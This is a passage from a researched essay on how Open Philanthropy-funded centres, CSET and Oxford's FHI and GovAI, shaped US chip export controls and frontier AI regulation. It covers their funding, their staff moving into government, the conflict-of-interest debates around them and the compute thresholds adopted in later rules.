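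Open Philanthropy also wrote that if Matheny left, it would have to reconsider its support. He left for the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another large grant.

Published totals for CSET's funding from Open Philanthropy disagree. Open Philanthropy's own records show $55 million in January 2019, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million in August 2021, a total of $101.92 million. CSET announced in 2021 that its main funder had added $42 million, bringing total funds to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million between 2019 and 2021. That equals $55 million plus $42 million, so the newspaper seems to have left out the $8 million grant. Nobody has explained why CSET's $42 million is about $3 million more than the August grant.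 The Examiner's dates are those of the awards, which CSET had until 2025 to spend. Over seven years, $102 million comes to about $14.6 million a year.

Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny, said the money let researchers work on important topics without short-term deliverables. He told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and the new one a validation of the centre's "positive policy outcomes". His remark suggests that staff believed effects on policy had helped to win the renewal. The long grants protected researchers from month to month, but CSET depended heavily on the next renewal because a single donor supplied nearly its whole budget.

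### The choke point

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) first set out the centre's argument about chips in December 2019. It argued that a country without AI chips couldn't keep up, because training a leading AI system could already cost tens of millions of dollars on specialised chips and far more on ordinary ones. It also argued that no country, including the United States, could make these chips alone, because the eight sectors involved, from basic research to distribution, were based in different places.

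Khan found that the sector with the fewest suppliers was manufacturing equipment, where three countries held more than 90% of the market. Supply was most concentrated in photolithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sold the most advanced type of machine, at over $100 million each, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold the next best type. Without these machines and the American and Japanese tools for other steps, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make chips with features smaller than 90 nanometres. Smaller features make chips faster and more efficient, and leading AI chips are typically made at 16 nanometres or below.

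Khan thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade, because it mainly lacked know-how that engineers acquire only by doing the work. Neither subsidies nor copied blueprints would supply it.

The proposal required little new law. American and international control lists already covered much of this equipment, but governments often granted licences to export it. Khan suggested that the United States agree with the Netherlands and Japan on a presumption of denial instead. He acknowledged that the leading toolmakers earned between 15% and 30% of their revenue in China, that some might move abroad to escape the controls, and that China could retaliate.

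Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that chipmaking equipment was a far better target for controls than general-purpose AI software. Flynn expected software controls to fail because companies gave the software away and wanted it to spread. They would also drive away foreign researchers and annoy the AI companies. Equipment was easier to control because only a few dozen of the best machines shipped each year, and they were too big to smuggle easily.

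Flynn was far less supportive of controls on the chips themselves, arguing that if the United States blocked chips while China could still buy chipmaking tools, China would make its own chips. Flynn's example was the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used locally designed ones, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Intel lost income, and the Chinese chip industry gained money and experience. Flynn therefore advised withholding the tools but continuing to sell most chips, except to dangerous buyers or for dangerous uses.

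This policy aimed to keep China dependent on foreign chips, as the title of *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) shows. If China bought its AI chips from abroad, it would have to consider its suppliers' wishes. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) still included a heading on the "benefits from China's chip dependence".

### What the 2022 rule took from CSET

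The October 2022 rule restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded set levels of computing performance, which stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI products there. It also restricted the tools, parts and American staff that China's most advanced chip factories needed.

The US government's controls on chipmaking tools follow CSET's papers closely. Its controls on chips depart from them by giving up China's dependence on imported chips, which Khan and Flynn had wanted to preserve. Flynn had supported chip controls only if tool controls came first, but the government introduced both at once. The Netherlands and Japan did not restrict their own companies' machines until 2023, which gave Chinese factories months to stock up.

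CSET (2023), the centre's annual report for its fifth year, says its work "helped inform thinking across multiple administrations" about chipmaking equipment. It adds that when the Biden administration "then moved to control advanced chips themselves", the centre turned to studying how China might rent the same chips through cloud services. That is a fair description, but the claim that its research was "the first to highlight" how much advanced chips mattered to AI and to national security is harder to accept. The Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government from 2018 to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced machine, so American officials had identified the choke point before CSET existed. In 2020 the same administration cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from chips made with American tools, and restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

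CSET seems to have contributed the narrower idea that computing power is the part of AI that governments can control. The 2022 rule fits that idea because it restricted chips according to what they could do for AI, while earlier measures targeted particular companies or a particular machine. In November 2018, Commerce officials had asked for comments on export controls for emerging technologies, including AI. Controlling software and algorithms was a serious alternative, and Flynn's paper was partly an argument against it. The government never imposed broad software controls, but AI companies were also lobbying against them, so the outcome doesn't show whose argument worked.

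Matheny was running CSET while he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. The commission's final report, in March 2021, urged the government to agree with the Netherlands and Japan on a presumption of denial for the two most advanced kinds of photolithography machine. Khan had proposed almost exactly this in 2019. By Haas's method, which follows an idea from person to person, this link is much better evidence of influence than a citation in a footnote.

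### People

Matheny held senior White House posts on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022. Tarun Chhabra, a National Security Council official and former CSET fellow, worked on the same subject. Alan Estevez became head of export controls at the Commerce Department in the spring of 2022. According to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Matheny and Chhabra told Estevez over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. Matheny had left to run RAND by the time the rule came out, but the planning began while he was at the White House. Khan, who wrote CSET's main chip papers, also joined the staff of the National Security Council.

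Ben Buchanan's move is the best documented. He taught at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny brought him into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profit organisations and state and local governments. The Washington Examiner obtained the paperwork under the Freedom of Information Act. Georgetown remained Buchanan's employer and kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university monthly. He took his instructions from the White House, where he became the National Security Council's director for technology and national security and later the president's special adviser on AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

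Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for Buchanan's work in government, whereas outside organisations pay for the congressional fellowships. But he could return to his job at a university centre that depended on one donor, and an official in that position might hesitate to offend the donor. There's no evidence that he ever had to choose between his government duties and the donor's interests.

Traffic also ran the other way. In October 2025, after leaving government, Estevez became a founding member of CSET's advisory board.

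### The fellowships in Congress

Former CSET staff also built a larger channel into government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a fellowship that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023.

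Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) revealed that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow was working on the proposal.

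Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley whom Politico also quoted, worried that Congress would focus on possible future catastrophes and neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She added that a licensing system would protect the companies that could afford to comply with it.

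Zwetsloot replied that Horizon didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or choose which office a fellow joined. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", while also valuing ideological diversity. That wording later disappeared. The text is consistent with mild selection for applicants with that interest.

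Later placements seem less uniform. By the Examiner's count, nine fellows went to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays arguing against fears of AI catastrophe. But there is a pattern on chips. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls", and another researched them inside the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped write it, and Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence bill.

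Companies also fund congressional fellowships. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supplying about 35% of the money for six new AI fellows in Senate offices. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had suggested the programme over dinner to the head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which ran it. Horizon contributed $150,000. The companies had no say over who was chosen or where they went. Nvidia, which loses sales to the chip controls, was therefore funding the same programme as Horizon, whose main funder's grantees had argued for those controls.

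Both sides blame a shortage of technical expertise among congressional staff. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has cut the budgets for staff who might have done its work. TechCongress, another fellowship, reported that two thirds of its fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so the offices never build up their own knowledge and have to ask for more fellows.

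### The charge of capture

Critics of CSET point to links between its funder Open Philanthropy and the AI company Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Moskovitz took part in its first funding round, of $124 million, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei and once shared a home with Dario. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grants for Open Philanthropy, had a seat on Anthropic's board by October 2023.

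Matheny and Chhabra, who spoke to Estevez over breakfast, both later held roles at Anthropic, which wants the controls kept. In September 2023 Matheny became a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. He gave up the position that December. Chhabra joined Anthropic after leaving government. He said on its behalf in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that it supports export controls because hardware is America's advantage "for the next several years".

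Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an inquiry into the suspicion. On 1 July 2024 he wrote to four federal bodies, including the Commerce Department, to ask for lists of staff on loan from outside. He wrote that large AI companies were in effect influencing policy "from the inside", and named Moskovitz as someone who paid officials' salaries (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

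Cruz's letter gives little support to the claim about chips. He asked who had carried out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and did not mention exports to China. His evidence about Moskovitz came from newspaper articles. He also confused a philanthropist with a stake in one AI company with the "large AI technology companies" themselves, and the title of the committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, made the confusion worse. But he was right that agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office, so nobody outside can count them.

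The April 2026 documents added little beyond the details of Buchanan's pay. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He noted that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET don't show that donors dictated anyone's opinions, and that donors often back people who already agree with them.

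### Dates and interests

The order of events counts against the theory that the controls were a favour to Anthropic. Khan published the argument in December 2019, before Anthropic existed. The controls came into force in October 2022, five months before Anthropic released its first public chatbot. The letter that the Examiner cites as evidence of Anthropic's support dates from 2025, after President Trump's return to office. Anthropic appears to have welcomed a policy it had no part in making.

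The dates don't rule out a conflict of interest, however. Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic while officials from a centre he financed were preparing rules that would hold back its Chinese competitors. He told Politico that any returns would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, though doing so in 2021 would have been more useful.

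The rule hurt the companies it regulates. Chip designers lost their best Chinese customers, and toolmakers lost the sales Khan had listed in his paper. Regulatory capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, requires the regulated industry to bring about the result, so the term doesn't fit here. Anthropic buys chips, so its interest differs from that of the companies that sell them. Other American AI companies, whose owners had no connection to CSET, gain the same protection from Chinese rivals.

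Much of the confusion comes from treating two rules as one. The controls of October 2022 concern China. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a separate rule, the AI diffusion rule, that would have limited AI chip exports to dozens of countries, Semafor reported. Technology companies pressed the Trump administration to reverse it, and in April Buchanan defended it at a symposium, as *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (Combs, 2025) reports. In May the administration said it would withdraw and replace the rule, but Semafor found months later that it had still not decided whether to write a replacement. The Examiner treats Buchanan's work on chips for China and the rescinded rule as the same policy, which would lead a reader to conclude that Trump had undone what CSET's people built.

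The 2022 controls stayed in place, and in April 2025 the new administration tightened them by restricting the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss. Later that year the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

A charge of capture also depends on whether the policy harmed the public, and the facts are disputed. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank with technology companies among its funders, argued that American chipmakers need foreign sales to pay for their next products, and that the controls were speeding up China's effort to make its own chips. Flynn had predicted in 2020 that controls on chips alone would speed up that effort. But Hanna Dohmen of CSET said in 2025 that China was still well behind in chip production because of American and allied controls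 on chipmaking equipment. Both could be true, since controls can slow China's progress for years while making it more determined to succeed.

The only part of the accusation that remains is the selection effect. Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million to a centre whose first director shared many of the funder's concerns, and to a fellowship that former members of that centre set up. It also funded the Oxford group that became GovAI, where researchers developed much of the theory about controlling computing power. When officials wanted advice on AI and China in 2021, the best-staffed source was one that a single couple had chosen to finance.

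### Where CSET disagreed with its friends

Some of CSET's later work challenged the view that made it famous, that chip controls matter because AI progress depends on computing power. A CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers found that they saw talent, more than computing power, as the main constraint on progress. Another CSET paper argued that the rapid growth in computing power for AI was slowing. The largest training runs have kept growing since, which weakens that argument, but the paper shows that CSET's staff were free to publish papers that contradicted its usual position.

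Murdick went further in the 2023 annual report, where he wrote that policy discussion "can drift toward groupthink" in areas such as "compute and AI governance". Many of the people discussing those subjects depended, as he did, on Open Philanthropy, which the same report thanked for over $100 million. The warning was mild and named no one, but he would have had no need to write it if he had simply wished to please his funder.

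CSET now states in its *Funding Policy* that it does "not advocate for policies", which is hard to reconcile with its early papers. Flynn wrote that controls on equipment "should be a high priority", which makes that paper issue advocacy in Pielke's sense, though Flynn advocated openly and gave reasons. Khan's 2019 paper is closer to honest brokering because Khan set out the harm the controls might do and left the decision to a later study.

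The best-known case of someone at CSET offending a powerful company came in October 2023, when Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions* with her CSET colleagues Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before helping to found the centre, and had sat on OpenAI's board since 2021. *Decoding Intentions* discusses how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It uses the idea of a costly signal, a statement or action that will hurt the sender if the sender doesn't mean it. A company that delays a profitable product for safety sends such a signal, because it gives up money that a bluffing company would keep.

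The paper applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had published a long account of the risks of its GPT-4 model, but its release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had pushed competitors to hurry and overshadowed that account. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, partly to avoid adding to the rush, and the paper treated this as a more convincing sign of restraint.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner about the paper. According to a New York Times report that November, he told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her and that criticism from a board member was damaging, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Senior people at OpenAI discussed whether she should leave the board. On 17 November the board, including Toner, voted to dismiss Altman, saying that he had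 not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to resign, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. She has since said that, after the paper appeared, Altman misled other directors to push her off the board. He disputes her account.

This episode is good evidence that a CSET author would publish something that led to her losing a position of great influence, but weaker evidence that the centre was independent of its own donor. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but by 2023 Open Philanthropy's personal and financial ties were closer to Anthropic, the company the paper presented more favourably. The paper's judgement may have been right, and Toner did not need Moskovitz's approval to reach it. But a test of independence requires a case in which CSET embarrassed Anthropic or Open Philanthropy, and no comparably strong example has come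 to light, the nearest being Murdick's remark about groupthink.

### Who runs and funds CSET now

Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, succeeding Murdick (CSET 2025). By mid-2026, CSET's *Our Team* page no longer listed her as interim. Like her predecessors Matheny and Murdick, she was on the founding team.

CSET's funding has changed more than its leadership. The donors named in the 2023 report were mostly foundations and individuals, and none was an AI company. CSET (2026) lists two donors who gave over $1 million in 2025, Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who chaired the commission on which Matheny sat, gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Apple gave a smaller sum, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Open Philanthropy isn't on the list, but its earlier grants may still be paying for work. The cumulative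 list in the *Funding Policy* adds Microsoft, Scale AI and a safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI companies.

Murdick had promised in the 2023 report to diversify the centre's funding, and critics of Open Philanthropy had asked for much the same. The new mix of funders ends the dependence on one couple and brings in companies that CSET's research directly affects. CSET's conflict-of-interest rules require employees to disclose their own holdings and outside work, and to withdraw from a project if necessary. The rules don't cover donors' investments, which was the problem critics raised about Moskovitz and will be a larger one if Google.org's gifts continue to grow.

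## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI, 2018 to 2026

CSET's main funder also supported an older and smaller group, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made one such risk, an AI system that nobody can control, famous outside philosophy. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed people who worried about this as "very fringe".

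In 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended up to about £13.4 million for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) over three years. That year, FHI also took in a research group on the politics of AI that the political scientist Allan Dafoe had started at Yale. The group is now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

### Dafoe's agenda

In August 2018 Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. He defined the problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" so that people develop and use advanced AI well, and divided the work into three parts. Researchers working on the "technical landscape" would ask what AI progress depends on, how fast it might go and whether outsiders could monitor it. Those working on "AI politics" would study how companies, governments, researchers and the public compete and bargain. Those working on "ideal governance" would ask which institutions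 the world would choose if it could cooperate.

The dangers Dafoe listed included mass unemployment, a world market run by a few companies, stronger dictatorships, instability between great powers, and a race in which competitors neglect safety. He wrote much less about software already in use, such as the risk scores that MIT's Media Lab and the Partnership on AI disagreed about.

An official in 2018 could have done little with this agenda. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the most impressive AI systems of its early days "were more or less toys". The agenda was more useful to a student looking for a thesis, because it turned a vague worry into questions that a political scientist or a lawyer could work on. In 2019, for example, Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about AI risks from accidents, misuse and "structure", meaning harm that comes from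 the way a technology changes everyone's incentives. The agenda's influence is much easier to find in people's careers than in any law. Zwetsloot went on to work at CSET and co-found the Horizon fellowships in Congress.

### Out of the university

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The freeze gave GovAI, which wanted to grow, an obvious reason to leave, and it left the university the next year. Dafoe went to DeepMind, and Garfinkel took over GovAI. For the next few years GovAI operated as a project of Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for the effective altruism movement. It counts 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation.

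In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty, but two other events may also have contributed. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a leading effective altruist donor, had collapsed and embarrassed the movement, and in January 2023 Bostrom had apologised for a racist email he sent in the 1990s. Neither event can have started the dispute with the Faculty, because the freeze came more than two years before both.

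Research on AI governance has continued at Oxford. The Oxford Martin School, which helped to launch FHI, now houses the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative under Robert Trager, a political scientist with long-standing ties to GovAI. Toby Ord, a philosopher who spent years at FHI, is a senior researcher there.

### GovAI's money and work in 2025

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and about 60% of it went on staff. It had 40 full-time staff at the end of the year, up from about 30, and its research team had grown from 11 to 17. In April it moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, where Google DeepMind is also based.

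GovAI names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as its institutional funders. It also thanks individual donors who gave through two online platforms. No AI company is on the list, but some of the people behind the money invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, led the company's first funding round, in which Dustin Moskovitz also invested. GovAI doesn't publish how much each funder gave, so outsiders can't tell whether it could survive losing one.

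GovAI lists 28 papers and reports and eight shorter pieces for 2025. Garfinkel writes of a "growing number of requests for expert input" from AI companies drafting safety policies and government bodies drafting public policy, but gives no figure. GovAI's staff act as brokers when they comment on the safety frameworks in which companies set out the risks they won't accept, and when they explain those frameworks to policymakers. This creates a risk, because a researcher who has helped a company write its framework may be reluctant to tell a minister that the framework is poor.

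At least one paper from 2025 suggests this reluctance has limits. Sophie Williams and colleagues at GovAI examined clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model first, and raised concerns about them. Anthropic was among the companies with such a clause. The criticism was technical and did little harm to anyone, but it applied to a company in which GovAI's donors had invested.

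GovAI's research subjects have changed since 2018. Alongside work on biological weapons, it now studies how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs and whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. It provisionally estimates that they are not. It plans more work to inform the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Governments have come to share Dafoe's view that AI matters, but GovAI has also moved towards questions that governments were already asking.

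### Where the people went

Dafoe became DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance. Miles Brundage, a researcher at FHI, joined OpenAI in 2018 and later led its policy research.

Jade Leung's career matters most for British policy. She helped to run GovAI while she was a doctoral student at Oxford, worked on governance at OpenAI, and then joined the British government body that tests advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute. By November 2025 she was its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The institute tests her former employer's products. Nothing public suggests that she has favoured OpenAI, and few people without experience at an AI company would have known how to build such a testing programme. But an official with that history needs others to trust her, as Ben Buchanan did when he went from Georgetown to the White House.

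These moves happened one at a time, but GovAI now trains people in groups. Its three-month fellowships drew 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. The annual report gives the number of people accepted as 81 in one place and 74 in another. If 81 is right, about one applicant in 220 got a place. Each fellow carries out a supervised project and meets people already working in the field. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Recent fellows have gone to the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several think tanks. GovAI has also seconded staff to Britain's technology ministry and the OECD.

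GovAI's ties to civil society seem much thinner than its ties to companies and governments. In November 2025 it held an event to mark two years since Britain's first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. The speakers it names were a minister, Leung, a former government adviser, a Stanford researcher, and people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI company Faculty. None came from a trade union, a consumer body or a civil rights group. If brokers have most power over the group with the fewest connections of its own, civil society needed GovAI's invitations most.

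GovAI's board links it to the other institutes. Its members include Ord, Helen Toner of CSET, and Tasha McCauley, who voted with Toner to dismiss Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023.

### *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), GovAI's best-known proposal, came out in July 2023, four months after the release of GPT-4. It argued that governments should regulate the most capable AI models before companies release them. It has 24 authors, four of whom gave GovAI as an affiliation. Eight were affiliated with AI developers: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research arm. A ninth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI.

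Markus Anderljung of GovAI and two OpenAI employees, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, did the most to write the paper and set its direction. Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy are among the many people thanked for comments. According to the paper, being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim. No author listed an affiliation with a trade union, a consumer body or a civil rights organisation. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that FHI produced with Cambridge researchers and others, had a slightly wider range of contributors, including one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

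Anderljung and colleagues based their argument on three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting them. Safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep finding ways round them. Models also spread quickly. When Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, copies were on public websites within a week. Many laws regulate AI where people use it, such as in hospitals or police forces. They reasoned that such laws would miss a criminal with a stolen model, and that the rules therefore have to begin during development.

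"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three measures. Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would write safety standards. Developers would report to regulators, who see little of what happens inside the companies. Governments would make sure that developers followed the standards, by methods ranging from voluntary certificates to fines to licences. A developer might need one licence to release a model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug, and perhaps another to train it. The precedent given for the training licence was the American rule that people who hold the most dangerous germs must register and accept inspections.

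The proposed standards were more modest. Developers would test for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine the model, restrict its release according to the risk found, and repeat the tests as new information came in. Both admirers and critics tended to forget that Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, and that only the riskiest activities would justify it.

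### Counting computations

A regulator who wants to supervise training has to know before it starts which models the rules cover, but nobody can reliably predict which abilities a model will have. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using the number of arithmetic operations in training instead, because developers plan this number in advance, it is hard to dispute, and models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. Their example threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which would have cost around $100 million in computing alone. Reaching it would take 10,000 chips, each completing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 116 days.

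Two sets of rules soon used the same kind of measure.

| | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | 10²⁶, as one option | Safety standards and reporting, possibly a licence |
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers report their training plans, security and safety test results |
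| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Developers notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft |

President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. The European rules for these models began to apply that August.

The evidence that the White House took its number from Oxford is weaker than it looks, even though the order came less than four months after the paper and used the same figure. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so anyone who wanted a round number that would cover the next generation of models but not the existing one would have arrived at 10²⁶. Anderljung and colleagues also drew on public estimates, and offered the figure as an illustration without recommending it. The order's separate threshold for biology departs from their scheme, which left narrow scientific models to other laws.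 The EU chose a threshold ten times lower, which covered models already on sale. Neither the White House nor the EU adopted licensing, the boldest idea in the paper.

Neither the executive order nor the EU Act cites academic sources, so showing a direct link to *Frontier AI Regulation* would require a draft or an official's testimony. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which lists the paper alongside the order and the Act as sources of possible requirements, is not independent evidence, because it is also a GovAI paper and Anderljung co-wrote it.

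There is a stronger case that the general idea of regulating AI through computing power came from this community. Researchers around FHI and GovAI worked on it for years, when few others did. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a large paper published in February 2024, set out their reasons. Outsiders can detect and count large numbers of chips and deny people access to them, and very few companies make the chips. Anderljung, Brundage, O'Keefe and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge co-wrote the paper with others. It appeared after the executive order, so it is more useful as an explanation of the approach than as evidence of who passed it on.

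The best-documented influence has come through individuals. Anderljung has worked in Britain's Cabinet Office on secondment and was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Leung called for outside testing of AI models and went on to run a British public institute that does it. But the institute tests models by agreement with the companies and has no power to refuse a licence.

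The word "frontier" also spread. Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, and the Bletchley summit that November was about "frontier AI". The paper did not coin the term, since its notes quote a definition from a study of model testing that DeepMind's Toby Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023. Both GovAI and the companies were using the word, and four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum three weeks after the paper came out. The EU never adopted it and wrote of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

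The word "frontier" affects what governments work on by drawing attention to the newest models of a few companies and away from, say, a cheap program that wrongly denies someone a benefit. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the harms of existing systems also needed urgent attention, but a taskforce named after the frontier will spend its money on frontier models. The Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* excerpts a 2023 article in *Science* that raised this worry while Britain was putting £100 million into the taskforce. The article called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and criticized companies for cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems.

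Better algorithms will also make any fixed threshold outdated, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, below the American threshold but above the European one. After four years it would take about 6 × 10²⁴, below both. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold automatically, as governments adjust tax bands for inflation. GovAI has since forecast how many models will cross various thresholds by 2028, and has published Ord's study of how AI governance changes when developers spend more computing on running a model and rely less on training.

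### Would licences protect the big companies?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, had commented on a draft of the paper. Within days of its publication he wrote a long reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that nobody can guarantee that every use of a general AI model will be safe, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. In his view, a government that insists on such a guarantee during development can only restrict who may have the model. Power would then collect in a few companies and the officials who license them, and everyone else would get whatever access those companies chose to sell. He wanted governments to regulate uses instead. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a related argument that June, adding that licences would be hard to enforce as the cost of training fell.

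The companies' behaviour made the suspicion reasonable. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured a new agency with the power to license powerful models, and two months later two OpenAI employees, Leung and O'Keefe, were among the paper's three main writers. By Carpenter's standard, though, a company's support for a proposal doesn't prove that the company had it written for its own benefit. Leung and O'Keefe had both worked with the Oxford group before they joined OpenAI, so they may have brought the idea with them.

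Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated the objection, conceding that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They proposed exempting every model below a compute threshold such as 10²⁶ operations, subsidising the compliance costs of smaller organisations, and giving governments the power to act against abuses of market dominance. They also suggested consulting many interest groups and making regulators wait before taking jobs in the industry, to guard against regulatory capture.

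This answers the worry about start-ups fairly well. A firm that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford the lawyers, and a university laboratory would fall far below the threshold. It does much less for companies that publish their models for anyone to download. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly if it proved dangerous, but nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have copied. They acknowledged this and suggested holding back such releases until they appeared safe enough. That rule would mainly restrict Meta and other publishers of open models, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind already kept their best models closed. People from the companies it favoured helped to write the rule, though there may be good safety reasons for it.

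### How the ideas spread

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published in *First Monday* in April 2024, studies FHI's intellectual world from the outside. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that for years she had noticed a tight-knit group at AI events. She began the research in 2022, when the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the group heavily.

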